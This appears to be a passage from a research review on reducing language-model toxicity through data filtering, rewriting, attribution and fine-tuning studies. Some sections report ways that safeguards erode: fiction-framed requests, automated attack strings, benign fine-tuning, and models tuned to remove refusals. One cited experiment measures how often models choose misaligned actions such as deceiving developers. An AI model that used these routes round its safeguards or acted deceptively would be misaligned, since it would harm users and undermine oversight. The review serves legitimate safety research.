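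Classifier errors also inflate the remaining toxicity, because the test scores each prompt by the worst of its 25 completions. If Detoxify wrongly flagged one harmless completion in 200, about 12% of prompts would have at least one false alarm, which is two thirds of the 17.6% measured for the smallest filtered model. Welbl and colleagues similarly found that most of the completions Perspective flagged from their strictest models were acceptable. False alarms probably don't explain all of the 17.6%, since the smallest penalised model scored only 2.4% with the same classifier. But that comparison is less reliable because the researchers also used Detoxify to choose their toxic queries, so the penalty would also suppress harmless words that Detoxify mistakes for abuse.

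Some of the toxicity came from the prompts. After filtering, the smallest model still produced toxic text for 43.2% of toxic prompts, and many of the benchmark's non-toxic prompts open sentences that people finished with abuse. Coalson and colleagues also used BOLD, a set of prompts from Wikipedia that mention professions, genders and other groups. On these prompts, filtering lowered the smallest model's toxicity probability from 0.217 to 0.089, about half the figure for the main benchmark's supposedly non-toxic prompts.

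The experiment was also small, with a corpus that the researchers estimate was about a twentieth of what their larger models needed for efficient training. A poorly trained model follows its context loosely and may produce an offensive word where a better-trained one would not. Increasing model size did not reduce toxicity within the range they tested. The filtered 1-billion-parameter Pythia had a toxicity probability of 0.201 on non-toxic prompts, slightly higher than the smallest model's. But both models were trained on the same billion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about models with enough data. The researchers trained each version only once, although the ranking of the methods was much the same in all four models.

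Abuse that Detoxify missed, together with false alarms and provocative prompts, could plausibly explain most of the remainder. Harmless text may have contributed, but the results can be explained without it. A stronger test would be to calculate influence scores on the filtered corpus and have people read the highest-ranked passages. If those were harmless text, such as recipes and match reports, there would be much better evidence that such text contributes to toxic output.

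### Rewriting toxic passages

Deleting a page also deletes its useful content. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the toxic passages instead, so that developers can keep the rest of their corpus. Trhlik and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, using a language model to write non-toxic versions, and found that the rewriting barely reduced bias.

Shao and colleagues gave their rewriting model more help than an instruction. They trained a second, smaller model on hate speech and ran it alongside the one doing the rewriting. At each step, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token and lowered the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favoured most. The further apart the predictions were, the more tokens they suppressed and the more strongly. They generated 18 versions of each text at different levels of randomness and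 kept the one with the highest value of

½ (1 − toxicity) + ½ (similarity to the original),

with Detoxify supplying the toxicity score and another model measuring how close the two texts were in meaning.

The researchers then fine-tuned several existing models on 640 rewritten texts and had them continue hostile or prejudiced statements from ToxiGen. The table shows toxicity probability for the kinds of hate speech the rewritten texts covered, such as racism and sexism, and for hostility towards disabled people, which the researchers had left out of those texts.

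| Model | Covered, before | Covered, after | Left out, before | Left out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

These reductions were large and extended to a kind of hostility that the rewritten texts did not cover. But they provide little evidence about the effect of cleaning a pretraining corpus, because all the models had already been trained on unfiltered web text, which 640 short passages cannot replace. Fine-tuning on 640 ordinary, harmless texts would have shown how much of the effect came from the rewriting and how much from any further training on mild prose.

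Part of the improvement may also come from repetition. The 25 completions of a prompt became much more alike. For GPT2-XL, the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.43 to 0.22. A model that keeps writing nearly the same sentence has fewer separate chances to write a toxic one, so its worst completion looks better even if its average hardly changes. Shao and colleagues also counted words typical of the original hate speech. In GPT2-XL's output on the covered categories, these words became 40% less frequent, while toxicity probability fell by two thirds. The word count is a crude measure, because its list includes "think" and "want" as well as slurs, but repetition would produce a gap in this direction.

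The rewritten texts are another reason for doubt. One original used a slur to assert that Jewish people were in charge, and its rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removed the slur but kept the conspiracy theory. Other rewrites reversed the original meaning. For example, an obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on."

The scoring formula encourages rewrites that remove slurs but keep the hostility. Suppose one rewrite of a hateful sentence removes only the slur and has a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.95. Another also removes the accusation and has a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.70. The first scores 0.925 and the second 0.845, so the accusation stays in the corpus. Detoxify was used both to help select the rewrites and to judge the fine-tuned models, so the results would not reveal this remaining hostility.

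### Preference pairs that taught models to comply

Tracing behaviour to training data is easiest when the developer has published all of the data, as the research institute Ai2 does for its Olmo models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a project that used influence functions to find which documents had shaped a model's social reasoning, such as its everyday moral choices. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, traced a growing willingness to carry out harmful requests, which is closer to toxicity.

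This behaviour appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Before that stage, OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but still refused without one.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how the researchers found the pairs responsible. They replaced the gradients of an influence function with the model's internal activity, which is cheaper to compute:

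1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before preference training and carried out afterwards. For each, they recorded the earlier model's average activity on both replies and subtracted the refusal from the compliant answer. The average of these differences represents the change in behaviour.
2. They did the same for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected reply from the preferred one.
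3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the change in behaviour.

Most of the top-ranked pairs consisted of a crude or harmful request, a preferred reply that complied and a rejected reply that refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 63% on 120 test requests. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced harmful replies by 84%.

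Goodfire compared this ranking with one that resembles a toxicity filter. A language model judged how much more toxic the preferred reply in each pair was than the rejected one, and the researchers removed the pairs with the largest difference. This worked better when they removed only a few pairs, but when they removed 30,000, both this method and one that uses gradients reduced the harmful behaviour less than the ranking by internal activity did. Using the language model was also the most expensive of the three methods, at about $500 compared with $30 for comparing internal activity.

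A toxicity filter that scores each reply separately misses part of what preference data teaches a model. Some of the preferred replies were obscene, and the filter would flag them. But the rejected reply in such a pair is a courteous refusal, which the filter would not flag, and training on the pair makes refusals of that kind less likely.

Later work applied a similar idea before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They looked for concepts that were significantly more common in either the preferred or the rejected replies. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), predictions based on these differences explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned from the roughly 260,000 pairs.

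Dolci also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and the researchers again found training examples that contributed to this. Many presented the request as fiction. In one, the user invented a lawless world, cast the model as a rogue AI and asked it to find a drug dealer there, and the preferred reply played along. A model trained on the unaltered data helped a user who claimed to be a novelist describe an illegal modification to a handgun, while a model trained on the corrected data refused. In its own account from September 2026, Ai2 attributes only part of the change to preference pairs of this kind.

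To check that the method finds real causes, Bhalla and colleagues altered the replies to 5% of the prompts to show a chosen trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. After training on the goblin version, a model mentioned goblins in about half of its replies, often in unrelated conversations. The researchers then tried to remove each trait in four ways. For broad traits, which spread through a whole reply, deleting the relevant tokens was less reliable than the alternatives, such as adjusting the reward or adding a prompt during training that accounts for the trait. If the same holds for toxicity, filtering should work better against slurs than against a contemptuous tone.

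These experiments deal with compliance and style, and none measured how often a model was abusive. They also succeeded only in part, since Goodfire could not fully remove two other habits it traced to Dolci: inventing web links and flattering users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a possible reason why some habits resist filtering. When Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on small parts of its instruction data, many general behaviours reappeared, even when the examples covered only coding or only reasoning. The post's best guess is that few of these behaviours come from a small set of responsible examples, and that almost any instruction data moves the model into the role of an assistant, which brings the behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception and responded much better to filtering,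 which fits Goodfire's results with harmful requests.

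## Adding 4chan posts to the training data on purpose

Most of the experiments so far tried to remove toxic text from the training data, but in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added more. They argue that developers should judge a corpus by the model they finally release, after fine-tuning and other adjustments, rather than by the base model. Models trained on filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity, and the researchers suspected that such models are also harder to detoxify later.

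Earlier work had found that detoxifying a finished model usually bypasses the mechanism that produces abuse rather than removing it. If later training can't remove the mechanism, a model that represents toxicity clearly might be better, because developers could suppress the toxicity without damaging anything else.

### Overlapping directions in a tiny network

A language model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for concept i as

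E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of two concepts, each with length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Shifting the activity ten units away from toxicity then also shifts it eight units away from informal speech, and the model loses some of its ability to write casually. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only two units.

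To test whether rare concepts overlap more, the researchers trained a network with only four internal dimensions on sequences of four symbols. Three random processes generated the sequences, each with its own rules for which symbol follows which, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When one process supplied little of the training data, its features overlapped heavily with others. As its share grew, the overlap fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

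By analogy, C4 may contain so little toxic text that a model trained on it represents toxicity in a direction shared with more common concepts. The toy result supports only a limited version of this idea. Once the rare features were no longer rare, they became only about as distinct as the others. Even the common features had an average overlap well above 0.43, the lowest possible for 12 directions in four dimensions.

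### Evidence from inside larger models

Li and colleagues then trained models with the Olmo-1B design, about a billion parameters each, on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the 4chan share rose.

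The researchers also looked for toxicity in the models' internal activity. They fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to each of the 384 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each probe predicted from its head's activity whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on C4 alone, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). More important for the hypothesis, the 4chan model had more heads with especially accurate probes, and suppression works best on such heads.

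In another test, the researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model, including "stupid". But the C4 model's list also contains "Gay", and the 4chan model's list contains "Jew" and "Jews". Neither direction represents only toxicity, so moving a model away from it might also discourage harmless mentions of these groups, as toxicity filters do. The researchers did not test for this.

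### Toxicity before and after suppression

To suppress toxicity, Li and colleagues used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates text without changing its parameters. At every step, they shifted the activity of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity, using weak, medium or strong steering. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each dataset. A lower loss on ordinary web text means the model kept more of its general ability.

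| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
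| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, and toxicity also rose across the other mixtures as the 4chan share increased up to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged it more than the C4 model. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity from about 14 to 25. At a similar loss, it has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, while the C4 model scored 13.3 with a loss of 2.88. At the same settings, the 4chan model still did better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against the C4 model's 19.8. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen statements,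 which may help explain why steering worked so well there. Weak steering did little damage to the 4chan model and still gave it the advantage on both tests.

This objection applies less to the results with ordinary later training, because the loss hardly varied. In that training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on instructions and sample answers, or used preference training on general-purpose data.

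| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After fine-tuning, all the mixtures had similar levels of toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model's score fell from 46.1 to 25.8, while the C4 model's fell only from 31.2 to 28.0. Preference training also barely helped the C4 model but cut the 10% model's score to 13.0. These results are the best evidence that early exposure to toxic text makes later detoxification easier.

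### Objections to the 4chan result

Li and colleagues tested only one small model design and one toxic source, though they say they give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. Perhaps a few documents in a hundred are toxic in ordinary web text, but they compared C4 with a far more toxic mixture. A developer deciding whether to delete that small share would need a comparison between a normal corpus and the same corpus after filtering. C4 also contained some toxic documents that its blocklist had missed.

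The benefit also depends on a later intervention that other people can remove. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep steering on. But if it publishes the parameters, anyone can turn steering off, and the 4chan model then scores 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the C4 model. Further training can also undo preference training. *IF-GUIDE* reports success with penalising toxic tokens during training instead, which needs no suppression afterwards.

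A test with deliberate attacks gives little evidence either way. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of tokens that make a model carry out harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the C4 model and 82% with the 10% 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but the difference between the models is only 15 requests and could be chance. The steered 4chan model was also much worse at predicting ordinary text, which may have made it less able to write a coherent harmful answer.

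The researchers also did not train a comparison model with harmless forum posts added, so they can't rule out that some of the effect came from informal conversation or from more text, rather than from toxicity.

### Using toxic text without teaching a model to write it

Park and Rudzicz had already used toxic text for detoxification, but they kept it out of the model that generated the output. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, further trained one copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic documents in a sample of OpenWebText. They then used this copy as a negative guide. For each possible next word w, they calculated

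Δ(w) = p_main(w) − p_toxic(w).

If the difference Δ is negative, meaning that the toxic copy gives the word a higher probability than the main model does, the method multiplies the main model's probability by e^(100Δ). Suppose the main model gives "moron" a probability of 0.03 and the toxic copy gives it 0.08. Then Δ is −0.05, and the probability falls to 0.03 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0002. A harmless word with a probability of 0.20 in the main model and 0.21 in the toxic copy also loses almost two thirds of its probability.

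On 1,225 especially provocative prompts, the guide reduced the share of toxic completions from 38.9% to 29.5%. Further training of the main model on non-toxic documents reduced it to 11.2%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 5.75%. Toxic text therefore helped, but clean text accounted for most of the reduction. If someone removes the guide, the main model is no more toxic than it would have been without the toxic documents.

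Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, achieved a similar separation within one model. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of Olmo 1B's pretraining, with toxic Reddit posts making up about 5% of the text. In one version of their method, the model still read passages that a classifier had marked as possibly toxic, but the training loss excluded them, much as one variant of *IF-GUIDE* excluded influential tokens. The model therefore learned to predict what people write after an insult, which requires some understanding of the insult, but was not trained to write the insult itself. It recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and it avoided the rise in toxic output seen in that model. The result held after instruction tuning.

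Training on only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition. Exposure to toxic text itself therefore seems to matter, which partly answers the question about forum style that the 4chan experiment left open. If better recognition is what makes a model easier to detoxify, developers might get that benefit without first making the model more abusive. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test steering.

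### Rewriting harmful pages and explaining them

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also argue against relying on deletion, but they don't recommend adding unedited abusive text. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones to add context and explain what was wrong with the original. For example, the model turned a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Shao and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues tested detoxifying rewrites that mainly replaced hostile wording, without adding such explanations.

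The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages so the model would learn to predict the tag near harmful text. During generation, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

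The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The researchers measured it after giving the models safety training and then fine-tuning them on mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
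| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added and used during generation | 8.4% |

Restricting the corpus to safe pages made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues think this was because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. But the restriction also narrowed the corpus in other ways, and training a model on an equally small random selection would have helped separate the explanations. The additions had a larger effect than the restriction. The final step again depends on a procedure that someone with the parameters can skip, but the fall to 20.0% does not.

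A follow-up by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten pages and refusals first appeared. With ordinary generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, with the additions introduced after that. With the tag-based search, introducing everything from the start worked better.

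These experiments measure compliance with harmful requests, which include fraud and hacking as well as harassment. A model can refuse to help a scammer and still insult people, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Filtering works well for scientific knowledge, though it ought to fail there too if the problem with filtering is that it leaves models ignorant of what they should avoid. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. A milder version used the same filter for that part, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that a neural classifier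 rated as safe.

On difficult multiple-choice questions about such topics, the unfiltered model answered 43.6% correctly and the mildly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Without the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had almost no effect on general knowledge, at 44.7% compared with 45.7%.

The effect also lasted. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

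The filtered models did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. They lacked the stored information but could still use it when it was supplied.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the most effective version replaced them with a placeholder excluded from the training loss. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a far weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power.

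Token filtering became more effective as models grew, and it preserved more related biology knowledge than document filtering did. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

### Lacking facts and lacking a disposition

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results differ from those for toxicity because knowledge and dispositions depend on training text in different ways. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. A specific scientific fact may occur in only a few documents, and a model that never saw them can't easily work it out. But insults use common words, and a model can pick up contempt from novels, arguments and news reports that no filter would remove entirely. A few hostile lines in a prompt may be enough to bring out the tone, while a user would have to supply a missing fact.

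Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. They had expected that not knowing medicine might make refusal harder to learn, but they think the model learned to refuse when it met unfamiliar tokens. This shortcut would not work for toxicity, because a model trained on non-toxic text has seen most of the words in an insult in other contexts.

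One of their experiments supports this explanation. Probes could easily separate medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models, but they did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to have learned which text was unfamiliar, but not much about what it meant. Document filtering did not give the same benefit, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

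Few studies have tested the distinction directly. O'Brien and colleagues did so with two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. They measured compliance with 250 harmful requests after various attacks. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to corrupt through fine-tuning, and much easier to corrupt with examples of compliance in the prompt. This fits the hypothesis, but the models were much smaller than those in the biology experiment, and the data, filter and attacks also differed.

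The thoroughness of the filters could explain some of the gap. The biology filter was designed to remove more than necessary, and technical terms make its subject easy to find. Toxicity filters miss a great deal, especially hostility expressed in ordinary words. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective for medicine. A toxicity filter with equally few errors might therefore produce more durable results than existing filters do. Rathi and Radford expect their findings to extend to dispositions, contrary to the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance*, but they did not test this.

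A later experiment shows that filtering can at least change how a model tends to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then asked base models to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, lowered the figure to 9%. Adding good examples therefore had a larger effect than removing text, as Cheruvu and colleagues had found with toxic replies.

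The experiment also produced a result similar to the 4chan one. A base model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, but after fine-tuning and preference training it did so less often than the unfiltered model given the same training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct. Timing seems to matter, because some models that received such stories only late in pretraining remained more misaligned even after fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers trained one model per mixture and tested it with two-option questions, so the result is weak support for adding harmful text on purpose.

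None of these studies compared the two kinds of filtering under the same conditions. A fair test would use equally accurate filters to remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and a scientific subject from another. Researchers would then train models of the same design on each copy and measure how much further training it takes to restore the abusive output or the knowledge of the subject.

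## Ordinary instruction data that makes safety-tuned models more toxic

Much of the reduction in current chatbots' toxicity comes after pretraining, when developers train the model to be helpful and polite and to refuse harmful requests. Companies and hobbyists then fine-tune the released models for their own purposes, such as answering customers' questions or writing better German. This can undo part of the safety training and bring back some of the toxicity it had reduced, even if the new data contain no abuse. The early chatbots that insulted people after polite fine-tuning, by contrast, had kept some of their old toxicity.

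### Six small models before and after Dolly

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) further trained the instruction-tuned versions of six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly. This Databricks dataset has about 15,000 instructions with answers, for tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. They trained each model for one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjust them.

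The test had 2,400 prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts: 1,000 chosen at random and 1,000 with very high toxicity scores. The other 400 dealt with race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, so the toxicity rates are far lower than those based on the worst of 25 attempts. Continuations counted as toxic if they scored above 0.5 on a hate-speech classifier. The classifier is meant to detect abuse of groups, so it may miss insults aimed at individuals.

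| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly | Most toxic prompts, before Dolly | Most toxic prompts, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
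| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 11.1% |

Instruction tuning had made all four models with a public base version less toxic. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised toxicity by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models. The exception, Llama-2, produced about ten fewer toxic continuations out of 2,400, but it had been the most toxic of the six before Dolly. On the random prompts, most changes were small. Phi-3.5 went from 12 to 14 toxic continuations per 1,000, although Gemma-2B went from 5 to 37.

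Hawkins and colleagues compared models in pairs by treating each model's scores as draws from a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, and estimating the probable range of the difference between the two averages. The range excluded zero for every model except Llama-2. A t-distribution gives little weight to extreme scores, so this method mainly compares ordinary continuations. The raw counts support the same conclusion. Even Phi-3.5, which had the smallest increase, went from 94 toxic continuations to 154, too many for the choice of prompts to explain. But the researchers fine-tuned each model only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

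They also say only that Dolly was not intended to contain toxic content, so it may include a few hostile lines. Those lines would have to be unusually influential to produce increases this large.

The researchers then tested 12 versions of the same models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Toxicity rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a Gemma-2B model tuned for customer support, and from 3.5% to 10.0% in one version of Phi-3. On the most toxic prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 tuned for Chinese was more toxic than the original, and one tuned for German was less toxic. Two versions had been deliberately modified to remove refusals. The Llama-2 version reached 10.0%, but the Gemma-2-2B version stayed at 0.8%, so a model can lose its refusals without becoming much more toxic. None of the 12 came with published safety results.

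### Forgetting old training or learning from new data

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. If models lose their safety training, their toxicity should return to the level of their base models. If they instead learn patterns from the new data, all models trained on Dolly should end up with similar toxicity.

Their own figures allow a rough check of the two explanations. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B ended just below their base models, as expected from forgetting, but Gemma-2B ended well above its base model, at 8.8% compared with 5.0%, and Llama-2 stayed well below its own. The six models' rates also moved closer together, from a range of 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly to a range of 5.8% to 8.8% after it. This fits learning from the new data, but it also fits forgetting, because the base models had similar rates to one another. With so few models, the two explanations are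 hard to tell apart.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Dolly and from Alpaca, a similar dataset from Stanford, using either the datasets' answers or answers the model had written itself. The model was far less likely to carry out harmful requests after training on its own answers than after training on the datasets' answers. Further training therefore does little damage by itself, and most of the damage comes from answers that differ from what the model would have written. This is compatible with both explanations, since a model trained on its own answers has little new to learn and little to make it forget.

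### Refusals lost to harmless data

Most research on this effect measures refusals instead of toxicity. An early demonstration was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share rated 5.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
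|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety consistently declined more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so these rates don't reliably indicate how often a model would insult someone. The same Llama-2 model that refused less often here did not become more toxic in the later experiment with Dolly.

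Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) selected the 100 Alpaca examples they expected to weaken Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety most. After training on them, the model carried out 71% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples and 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. With examples from Dolly, the rates were 53% for the selected examples and 8% for random ones. Many of the most damaging examples were lists, answers in bullet points or math problems. These contain nothing toxic for a filter to detect, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also notes that benign examples can evade toxicity detectors entirely.

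Leaving out the worst examples may not be enough to preserve a model's refusals. In a study by He and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 of the least damaging Alpaca examples led to compliance with only 3.8% of harmful requests. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), even the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training led to compliance rates above 52%. The paper concludes that the choice of examples affects how severe the damage is, but the general drift caused by fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals.

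The effect persists in newer and larger models. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, this happened in all 21 trained on Alpaca, 18 trained on Dolly and 15 trained on a set of programming instructions. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, while its fine-tuned versions that lost refusals complied with between 34% and 59%.

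Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The mathematics problems weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. The earlier finding about mathematics in Llama-2 therefore does not apply to all models, and whether a subject is risky depends on the model and probably on how the examples are written. General instruction datasets may do more damage because they teach a model to answer any kind of request directly, but the experiment did not test that feature on its own.

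### Suppression that leaves the toxic patterns in place

A likely explanation is that safety training makes a model less prone to use the patterns of insult and threat it learned during pretraining, but doesn't remove them from its parameters. Later training on unrelated text would then change some of the parameters that suppress these patterns, making the model more likely to use them again.

Suppose pretraining gives "moron" a probability of 10% after "my neighbour is a", or odds of 1 to 9. Safety training then lowers the word's score by 4 on the logarithmic scale that models use, which multiplies the odds by e⁻⁴ and reduces the probability to 0.2%. If fine-tuning on recipes shrinks this reduction from 4 to 2, the probability rises to 1.5%. The model becomes about seven times as likely to write the insult, even though no recipe contained it.

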